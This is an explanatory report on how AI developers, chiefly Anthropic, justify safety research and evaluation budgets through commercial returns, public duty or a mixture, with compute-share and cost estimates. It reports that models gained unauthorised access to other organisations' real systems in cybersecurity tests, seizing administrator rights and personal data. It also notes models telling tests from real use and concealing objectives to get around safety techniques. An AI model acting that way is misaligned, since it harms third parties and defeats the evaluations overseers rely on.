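# How AI developers justify safety research and evaluation budgets: commercial returns versus public duty

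## What is a safety budget, and what are the two ways of justifying it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer's safety budget is the money, computing power and staff time it assigns to safety research, evaluation and safeguards. Safety research aims to understand, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes making them reliably do what people intend. Evaluation means testing a model, before or after release, for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Developers justify the budget by arguing that it helps the business or that they owe it to the public.

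The question matters most at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The term has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for regulation, would apply it to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

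### What the budget buys

Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of its Claude model worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the copies worked for more than 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of compute (computing power, mostly time on specialised chips) and recovered 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. This was a single task with a measurable score, so the result may not carry over to research that can't be scored. Still, developers can now use compute for some of the work that previously required staff time.

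Interpretability research studies the internal activity that produces a model's answers. For example, a researcher might search for a pattern that appears when the model gives false answers but not when it gives true ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), counts the ability to see what a model is actually doing among the things that determine whether people lose control of it.

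A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious damage. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In red-teaming, which is less structured, a group of people or an automated system plays the adversary and looks for weak points, adapting its attacks to the system being tested. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do.

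Neither kind of test can show that a model is safe, and a developer that doubles its testing budget may not learn twice as much. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or access.

Safeguards are meant to prevent harmful uses of a model. The standard example is a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those that would help someone build a weapon. Developers can also vet users before giving them access to a powerful model. Monitoring means watching how people use the system after release and closing the accounts of those who use it for crime. Security protects the model itself, above all its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy. One simple security measure is restricting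 which employees can move the file that contains them.

Developers also give staff time, access and sometimes money to outsiders who test their work, though trade secrets can limit what those outsiders publish. A recent example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that assesses frontier models. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

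### Who divides the compute and the staff

Most safety research and evaluation needs the same chips as the rest of the business. A frontier developer uses compute to serve customers, to build stronger models (capability research) and to do safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. While a chip runs a safety experiment, it is not earning revenue or training the next model.

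Senior managers make the division, and teams bargain with them. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (taekim), Brockman recalls years of scarcity at OpenAI and describes compute allocation as the subject of the company's most intense internal conversations. A Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes Google's arrangements in more detail. Researchers at Google Brain, one of the company's two former AI labs, once received credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices moved with demand. Google merged the labs into Google DeepMind in 2023. The company now uses a central process to weigh customers' needs against long-term research, and its leaders concentrate on giving Google DeepMind what it needs to build leading models. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some researchers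 abandoned their work. The article is about research in general, but a safety team draws on the same supply of chips.

Researchers tend to go where the compute is. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that some researchers work on language models because that is where the chips and promotions are, whatever their own interests. Hiring more safety researchers is of limited use if they then have to wait for compute. Jan Leike helped to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future, more capable systems. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as Fortune (2024) reported.

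Money is often easier to find than compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Yet he expected it to need more compute than the roughly $800 billion worth it had already committed to buy. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, called the company "compute constrained" even though it also had the money. Security and outside testing, however, probably depend more on skilled people and on management's willingness to grant access than on chips.

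A call to spend more on safety is incomplete unless it says where the compute will come from, because the source determines how much the developer gives up. Gan's economic model assumes that 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and that the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute. These are assumptions, not measurements of a real company. Suppose the developer doubles the safety share to 10 percent. If the extra five points come from capability research, its pace falls to √(45/50), or about 95 percent, of what it was. If they come from customers, customers lose a ninth of their compute and the next model arrives on schedule.

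The size of the safety share also depends on what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a format in which developers would publish their compute use, with an illustrative breakdown:

| Use of compute | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data feeds back into training | 2% |
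| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Classifiers have their own line because they run alongside customer traffic. They fall outside R&D compute, the computing power a developer uses for research and for training models. A safety share of R&D compute may therefore leave out part of the safety budget. One such share is the 6 percent that Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Dean and Larsen also classify any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it makes the model safer. Under their rule, research that teaches a model to follow instructions more faithfully would probably not count as safety work. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give. Two developers doing identical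 work could honestly report very different safety budgets.

### The commercial case, the public duty and the mixed justification

The commercial case for safety spending is that it earns or saves the developer more than it costs. For example, it may win a contract with a customer who wants a dependable model, or prevent a lawsuit. This is a forecast about the developer's own finances, so it fails if evidence shows that the spending does not pay for itself.

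The public duty justification is that a developer owes safety spending to the people its technology may harm, whether or not the spending is profitable. Much of the harm would be what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and most people neither own Anthropic shares nor pay for a subscription. Amodei argues that the size of the risk is not fixed, but depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI systems and the societies that govern them. If he is right, developers cannot treat the danger as something outside their control.

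A company can make a similar duty part of its legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The mixed justification is the claim that a developer must succeed commercially for its safety work to have influence. One of its premises is that outsiders cannot do the work well. Anthropic (2026), in the research agenda of its in-house institute, repeats its long-held view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Building such systems is expensive, so the developer needs revenue to do the research at all. This justification treats profit as a means to safety work, whereas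 the commercial one judges safety spending by whether it is profitable. When a rival pulls ahead, the mixed justification can support moving chips out of safety research to keep up, because a developer that falls behind loses the position from which it hoped to do good. Whether it supports a larger or smaller safety budget depends on how much influence commercial success really brings.

### Motive, stated reason and budget rule

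These justifications may not be the actual cause of the spending. A developer's motive is the reason its decision-makers act on, its stated reason is the one it gives an audience, and its budget rule is the procedure that sets the amount.

Outsiders disagree about how developers' motives differ from their stated reasons. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, reduce their commercial advantage. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety narrative as a way of reinforcing its market position. Both suggest a commercial motive behind the language of duty. Mowshowitz suspects nearly the reverse, that in the prospectus Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because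 it wanted to sound like a normal company. All of them could be partly right, and public statements alone will not settle the disagreement, because a company addresses regulators and investors in different terms and its staff have motives of their own.

The budget rule is easier to check, at least for someone with access to the accounts. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligent systems over the next four years. The promise reads as a fixed share, but according to Fortune, the Superalignment team's actual compute budget was reassessed every quarter, which makes it a recurring negotiation. A developer can also adopt a conditional rule, under which a worrying test result triggers more safeguards, or it can fund each project that promises a return. A firm that sincerely feels a duty but renegotiates its safety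 budget every quarter may spend less on safety than a cynical firm with a fixed share.

### One example: a filter, a test and a piece of basic research

Suppose a developer has three proposals before it, each costing $10 million. The figures are invented.

The sales team wants a refusal filter, so that a bank's chatbot declines abusive or improper requests. Several banks have asked for it, and their contracts would bring in $30 million of profit. The banks, the developer and the chatbot's users all benefit. The commercial case covers the whole cost, so the developer doesn't need to appeal to duty. The banks will also influence what the filter does well, so it will be good at catching whatever embarrasses a bank.

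Another team wants to test whether the next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The test would benefit the people whom such a weapon might infect, almost none of whom have ever dealt with the developer. Say the test costs $10 million, brings in $1 million from reassured customers and saves $2 million in expected legal costs. Commercially, it loses $7 million, and a bad result would increase the loss because the developer would then have to build safeguards or delay the release. A stricter liability law could change that calculation. Public duty supports the test even without such a law, because the developer has the same duty to the people at risk whether the test returns $3 million or nothing.

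The research team wants to develop a method for detecting when a model behaves differently under test than in real use, and to publish it so that every rival can use it. The work would cost $10 million. If five developers would each gain $4 million from the method, it is worth $20 million to the industry, but no single developer would recover the cost, and each would rather a competitor paid. Public duty supports the research, since a rival's unsafe model endangers the same people, but it doesn't settle which of the five should pay. The mixed justification is strongest here, because a developer at the frontier has the advanced models that the work requires and can influence systems it did not build when rivals adopt the method.

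The justification depends more on the particular proposal than on the type of work. If the developer widens the refusal filter to block detailed questions about viruses, some biologists with legitimate reasons to ask will cancel their subscriptions. The type of work is the same, but the developer would now have to justify it by public duty, because the wider filter loses customers to protect strangers.

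## What reasons do developers give for their safety spending?

Developers tend to tailor their reasons to the audience. They mostly write about danger to other people when they address governments and the public, but write about danger to the company when they address investors. Anthropic is the easiest developer to compare across audiences because it has explained itself to the public in an essay, to policymakers alongside a political donation, and to investors in a prospectus, where a misleading statement can lead to a lawsuit.

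### Statements of purpose across the industry

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first. This is a very direct statement of public duty. But OpenAI's justification was mixed, because it also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and that advocating for safety would not be enough by itself. It promised, however, to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work).

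On September 21, 2026, nine days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI appealed to governments for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI, as Jordan Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The appeal was duty-based because OpenAI cited the danger of the technology, but Mills also reports critics who think such rules would protect large companies from smaller rivals.

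Google made its best-known promise, "Don't Be Evil", to investors in its 2004 prospectus. The motto had no legal force, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Google DeepMind gave a more qualified account of its duty in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, written for the public and policymakers. It argued that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them, and it recommended those safeguards to the industry. A company that sincerely believes in this duty can accept the argument and still spend nothing until its competitors do.

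Microsoft makes the commercial case more clearly in its annual reports, where it has warned shareholders that flaws in its AI products could bring legal liability and damage its reputation. Safety work is therefore presented as a way to avoid losses. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta presented it as a way to protect national security while promoting innovation, an appeal to duty aimed largely at governments. xAI, which develops the Grok models, linked safety to its mission of helping people understand the universe in its August 2025 risk framework. That reason is closer to duty than to commerce, but it gives little idea of how much the company thinks it owes or to whom.

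The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, like Anthropic and the other companies above, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The promise is duty-based because it applies no matter how profitable the model would be.

### What Anthropic told investors

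Anthropic's stated purpose has changed little since its founding. Willison (2026) quotes its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The October 2026 prospectus replaces this with humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic must balance that purpose and shareholders' returns with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". This last phrase comes closest to a public-duty reason for safety spending, since it covers people who have never bought anything from the company. However, the requirement does not specify how much weight each interest gets, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

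The warnings about harm are unusually long. Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risk factors, according to Nolan, and acknowledged that people fear catastrophe even "within our organization". It described systems that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also said that its models now do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic expects its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result. If so, the company would have to spend more on evaluation each year just to know as much as it did before.

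Safety evaluations can harm third parties. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Madison Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

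Anthropic also acknowledged the conflict between its commercial and safety aims. It told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence, and that capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. The disclosure clearly describes how commercial success could crowd out safety work, though a company has legal reasons to disclose such a conflict whether or not it expects one.

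Most of these passages treat harm as a risk to Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that the filing presents job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe as risks to the company and does not count the harm its products could do to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to tell investors about risks to the company, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it does show which harms a purely commercial argument would leave out. One of Chakravorti's examples is a Polish doctor whose skills eroded through over-reliance on an algorithm. By his count, the prospectus mentions over-reliance once and the loss of skills not at all. A hospital is unlikely to sue Anthropic over doctors who slowly became worse at reading scans, so a safety budget based on these risks would probably include nothing for that problem.

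Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to outsiders. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but he says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

#### When a safety position loses customers

A common commercial argument is that businesses prefer to buy from a developer they trust. A later section examines whether they pay more for safety. But Anthropic had to explain to investors in its prospectus how one of its safety positions might drive customers away.

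Anthropic had refused to allow the American government every lawful use of its models, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and ruled that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

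Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Other customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal concerned permitted uses of the models, not budgets, but it is relevant because a company motivated only by the commercial case would have had strong reasons to give way. Expected commercial gain is an unconvincing explanation for the decision, because it was very uncertain in February whether Anthropic would gain more from customers and employees who admired the stand than it would lose in government work.

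Speaking openly about danger also creates a legal risk, which a developer can avoid by saying nothing about catastrophe. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

#### What the company says it will give up

Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". The legal duty to balance several interests allows directors to accept lower profits, but he found the company's position on slowing down, the most expensive sacrifice under discussion, to be conditional. By his reading, Anthropic is prepared to accept embedded evaluators (outside testers who work within the company) even if other developers do not, but the rest of its proposal for pacing frontier development would have to apply to the whole industry.

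Ortutay reports that Anthropic also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its founders committed to donate 80 percent of their wealth. These large commitments add to the safety budget only if someone spends the proceeds on safety work. Their value also rises with the share price, so founders who plan to give away most of their wealth have an altruistic reason to increase it. The pledge therefore does little to reassure anyone who worries that the company will put growth before caution. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether American developers would loosen their guardrails when competing with Chinese models that answer more freely.

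### What Anthropic said in 2023

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic wrote for the public and other researchers when the company was much smaller, gives a fuller explanation of why a safety organisation should build frontier models. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human ability, so nobody could study them on weaker ones. It also said that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic added that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody must have one to demonstrate it.

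Anthropic acknowledged that this created "a difficult trade-off". Safety research that required ever larger models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic gave the example of the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic presumably gave up revenue and an early lead by waiting.

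The essay also gives a commercial reason for safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more useful and therefore more valuable, so some people in the field doubted that it counted as safety research. Anthropic insisted that it did, and suggested that showing safety techniques to be profitable might encourage other developers to invest in them. In this argument, profit is a way to persuade companies that do not share Anthropic's sense of duty.

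What the safety budget should pay for depended on how hard the problem proved to be. Anthropic described a range of possibilities:

- If existing techniques were nearly sufficient, it would use them to speed up beneficial applications and might shift effort towards misuse and social disruption.
- If safety required a major scientific effort that could succeed, it would develop better methods and spread them.
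- If the problem was essentially unsolvable, it would gather evidence of that fact and sound the alarm, so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems.

It added that it should act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

The prospectus puts more emphasis on winning. Anthropic now tells investors that its success largely depends on having the best model on the market, while the 2023 reasons mostly support having access to a model close to the frontier. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic charges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression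 that they would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic departed from that position with Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

Some of the difference comes from the type of document, since investors need to know what could make their shares lose value, and falling behind obviously could. But if Anthropic's description of its business is accurate, a safety team asking for more chips in 2026 faces a stronger internal argument against the request than it would have in 2023.

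### The mixed justification and its critics

The forum commenter kouteiheika mockingly quotes a passage that describes Anthropic's position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. The commenter replied that the company was working with the military, and that the greater risk was the rich and powerful monopolising the technology.

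If no single company can stop the development of powerful AI by declining to take part, a careful developer that withdraws gives up its researchers' access to frontier models and loses its customers to a competitor that may take fewer precautions. If it stays, it can build safety methods into products that people use, where rivals may copy them, and it can show governments dangerous capabilities in a working system. Donors are unlikely to pay for the necessary compute for long, so on this view a developer whose safety spending made it uncompetitive would soon be unable to fund that spending.

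In a hypothetical case, a careful developer spends 10 percent of its $20 billion annual research budget on safety, while the company that would otherwise take its place would spend 2 percent of the same budget. By staying in the market, the careful developer adds $1.6 billion of safety work a year. But if the extra competition leads every developer to release each generation of models six months sooner, it is not obvious that the added safety work makes up for the lost time. The case for staying is much weaker if the replacement would have been nearly as careful, or if the developer's presence speeds up the others.

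The most damaging objection is that this reasoning can excuse any commercial decision. A developer can say that it needs the revenue to preserve its influence whether it is releasing a model early or removing a safeguard that annoys customers. In his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complained that the 2023 essay did not discuss anybody's incentives. He pointed out that founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim to resist it needed an extended defence. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic published. If they would not, Anthropic would have much less influence than promised.

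One reply to this objection is that the argument has built-in limits. OpenAI's Charter named a circumstance in which the company would stop competing. In 2023 Anthropic planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. These conditions answer the objection in principle, because they identify decisions that commercial advantage cannot excuse. They are less convincing when the developer alone judges whether a condition has been met and can rewrite it afterwards. Anthropic wrote that signs of the pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot", so recognising them would depend heavily on the judgement of people with a financial interest in overlooking them.

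Defenders can also point to sacrifices Anthropic has made, including delaying the release of Claude and losing government business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost", but argues that a developer can be the best available option and still be inadequate. He thinks Anthropic looks good if the technical problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. His argument limits the mixed justification, which compares a developer only with its likely replacement and so does not establish that either company spends enough on safety.

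Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who makes this choice takes on a greater responsibility "to change the circumstances" that seem to force it. He argues that a developer that builds dangerous systems because of the race should be working very hard to end the race.

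Anthropic has made some effort of this kind. In February 2026, it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political advocacy group, citing the danger of misuse and of systems that act outside their users' control (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei has since called publicly for the industry to pace its development. The donation equals less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue, based on the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter. But money may be a poor measure of political effort, since a company's support for a law can matter more than its donations. Mowshowitz judged that a leaked Anthropic draft bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

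Appealing to both commercial returns and public duty gives a plausible reason for a careful developer to exist and to earn a lot of money. It gives much less guidance on any particular decision about the safety budget. A developer that used this justification honestly would have to say beforehand which commercial opportunities it would give up for safety, and let someone else check whether it did.

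### Are the warnings sincere, or are they marketing?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. An Associated Press story, carried in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), suggested that the companies might have something to gain in the approaching midterm elections and from stock market listings that stood to make money for them and their investors. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a version of the same story, reports the view of experts, analysts and former government evaluators that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

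*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter published in response to the share offering, says more bluntly that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it races to build the technology it warns about. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

The letter's signatories disagree about AI. Soares, who believes that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone, signed it alongside Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with opposite views of the danger can therefore both accuse Anthropic of marketing. Those who think the danger is exaggerated may see the warnings as advertising for a powerful product, while those who think it is real may accept the warnings but object that Anthropic uses them to look like the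 responsible choice.

Soares complains that Amodei says too little about the danger. According to Soares, when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Yet Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. If extreme warnings were simply good advertising, a national television interview would have been a natural place to repeat that figure.

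Several people who know Anthropic well think that its concern is real. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, a former employee, compares the company's outlook to that of the Los Alamos physicists after the first nuclear test, whom he imagines concluding that humanity must learn to live together peacefully or die. He also recalls, though, a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him while he worked there. His account suggests that the same people can be both frightened of the technology and attracted by the money.

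The prospectus is limited evidence that Anthropic's concern about AI risk is sincere. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic used to have little to lose by talking about existential risk, because the subject distinguished it from competitors, whereas it can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. That makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger. But a company usually faces less legal risk from warning investors too much than from leaving something out, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted a long list of risks even if its executives were privately relaxed. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic lost business that it could have kept by giving way.

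Sincere concern for safety can also be commercially useful, particularly in recruitment. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned within the year, saying that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing.

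## How much do developers spend on safety?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most detailed public figure. The company estimated that safety research took about 6 percent of its R&D compute in the week of July 13–20. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic measures compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can count chips and inspect what they are running more easily than check how much time researchers spend on safety.

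### What the 6 percent includes

Anthropic calls the 6 percent a conservative estimate because it used a narrow definition. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the figures, Anthropic left out work that improves a model's capabilities as well as its safety, as Dean and Larsen would. It also left out the compute that runs safety classifiers.

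The share was about 12 percent when Anthropic counted only the R&D work done by AI. Large training runs probably account for the difference, since they use enormous numbers of chips and are mostly capability research. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute is a poor measure of total effort. An interpretability researcher might spend months studying a finished model on a small number of chips. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain every low share. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of struggling for compute, so at least some safety researchers would use more if they had it.

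Data from a single week gives a rough idea of the safety share, but not of its trend or usual level, because the share changes as training runs start and stop. For example, if safety teams use 6,000 of a company's 100,000 R&D chips, their share is 6 percent. If a training run then ends and the company lends 40,000 chips to its customer business for two weeks, safety teams are using 6,000 of the remaining 60,000, and their share rises to 10 percent without any additional safety work. Anthropic described its measurements as prototypes and acknowledged that comparing developers would require a common method and independent checks.

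### Converting the share to money

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data on the industry. The week in July falls within that quarter. To estimate the cost of the safety research, one multiplies the $10 billion by the fraction that went to R&D, and then by 6 percent. The fraction is an assumption here:

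| Assumed R&D share of compute | R&D compute, per quarter | Safety research at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $4.0 billion | $240 million |
| 55% | $5.5 billion | $330 million |
| 70% | $7.0 billion | $420 million |

Gan's economic model implies an R&D share of 55 percent, and the example disclosure by Dean and Larsen implies 68 percent. Both are within the assumed range, but neither comes from a real company's accounts.

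The calculation also assumes that safety research ran on chips of average price, but Anthropic's chips vary a lot in price. The company disclosed that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in Q3, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Suppose that this $5.0 billion is half of the total, that short-term chips cost twice as much per hour, and that half of all compute goes to R&D. Safety research would then cost $300 million at the average price, $225 million if it ran only on the cheaper chips, and $450 million if it ran only on the expensive ones. The highest figure is arguably the most relevant to a manager deciding whether to continue the research, because Anthropic could have rented fewer of the expensive chips if it hadn't done that research.

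*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. The estimated $240 million to $420 million for safety research is between 1.4 and 2.4 percent of that. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But the upper estimate for safety research in this one quarter of 2026 is close to the $433 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023.

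Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold each year, or roughly 41 percent each quarter. If the amount of R&D compute grew at the same rate, a safety team that kept the same chips from July to October would go from 6 percent of that compute to a little over 4 percent. To keep its share, the team would need 41 percent more compute every quarter and enough worthwhile experiments to run on it. A falling share could therefore mean that managers were giving a team too little compute, or just that the team's compute was growing more slowly than the company's.

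None of these amounts includes salaries, outside testing or classifiers. In Dean and Larsen's example, classifiers use 4 percent of all compute, the same share as research that has minimal effect on capabilities. If that were true of Anthropic, classifiers would cost another $400 million a quarter, and the compute part of its safety budget would be about twice as large as the 6 percent suggests.

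### What is known about the other developers

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). An overhead is normally a percentage of the work it applies to. If the monitored work took a quarter of OpenAI's compute, a 20 percent overhead would increase the company's total by 5 percent. The figure is a different quantity from the fifth of its compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment in 2023. It also doesn't mean that OpenAI spends three times as much as Anthropic, whose 6 percent is the share of R&D compute that goes to research, not monitoring.

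Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute more easily than how the developer divides it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI expresses each company's capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, using disclosures about electrical power where possible, along with financial filings and analysts' estimates. The totals combine research, training and serving customers, so working out the safety share still requires information from inside the company.

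Evidence of what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do about safety is easier to find than evidence of what they spend on it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides some evidence of their safety work. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. The indicators include dangerous-capability evaluations, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

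These grades measure spending only indirectly. They also depend on a company's legal structure, its treatment of whistleblowers and its public statements, some of which cost very little to improve. For example, a company could raise its grade without adding to its safety budget by publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot. It could also double that budget and get the same grade if it kept the work secret.

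The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI is not on the institute's list of companies that answered its survey, so it may have safety staff whom outsiders couldn't see. Still, a substantial safety team would normally leave some trace in papers and public evaluations. The finding is good evidence that xAI's team was small relative to those of its rivals, but it doesn't show that xAI had no safety staff.

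The institute notes that Meta pays bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders who find flaws, and that these cover catastrophic risks. Meta therefore spends something on finding such risks, but we can't tell how much from the existence of a bounty programme. If a company offers a $1 million prize and never has to award it, it spends only what it costs to run the competition.

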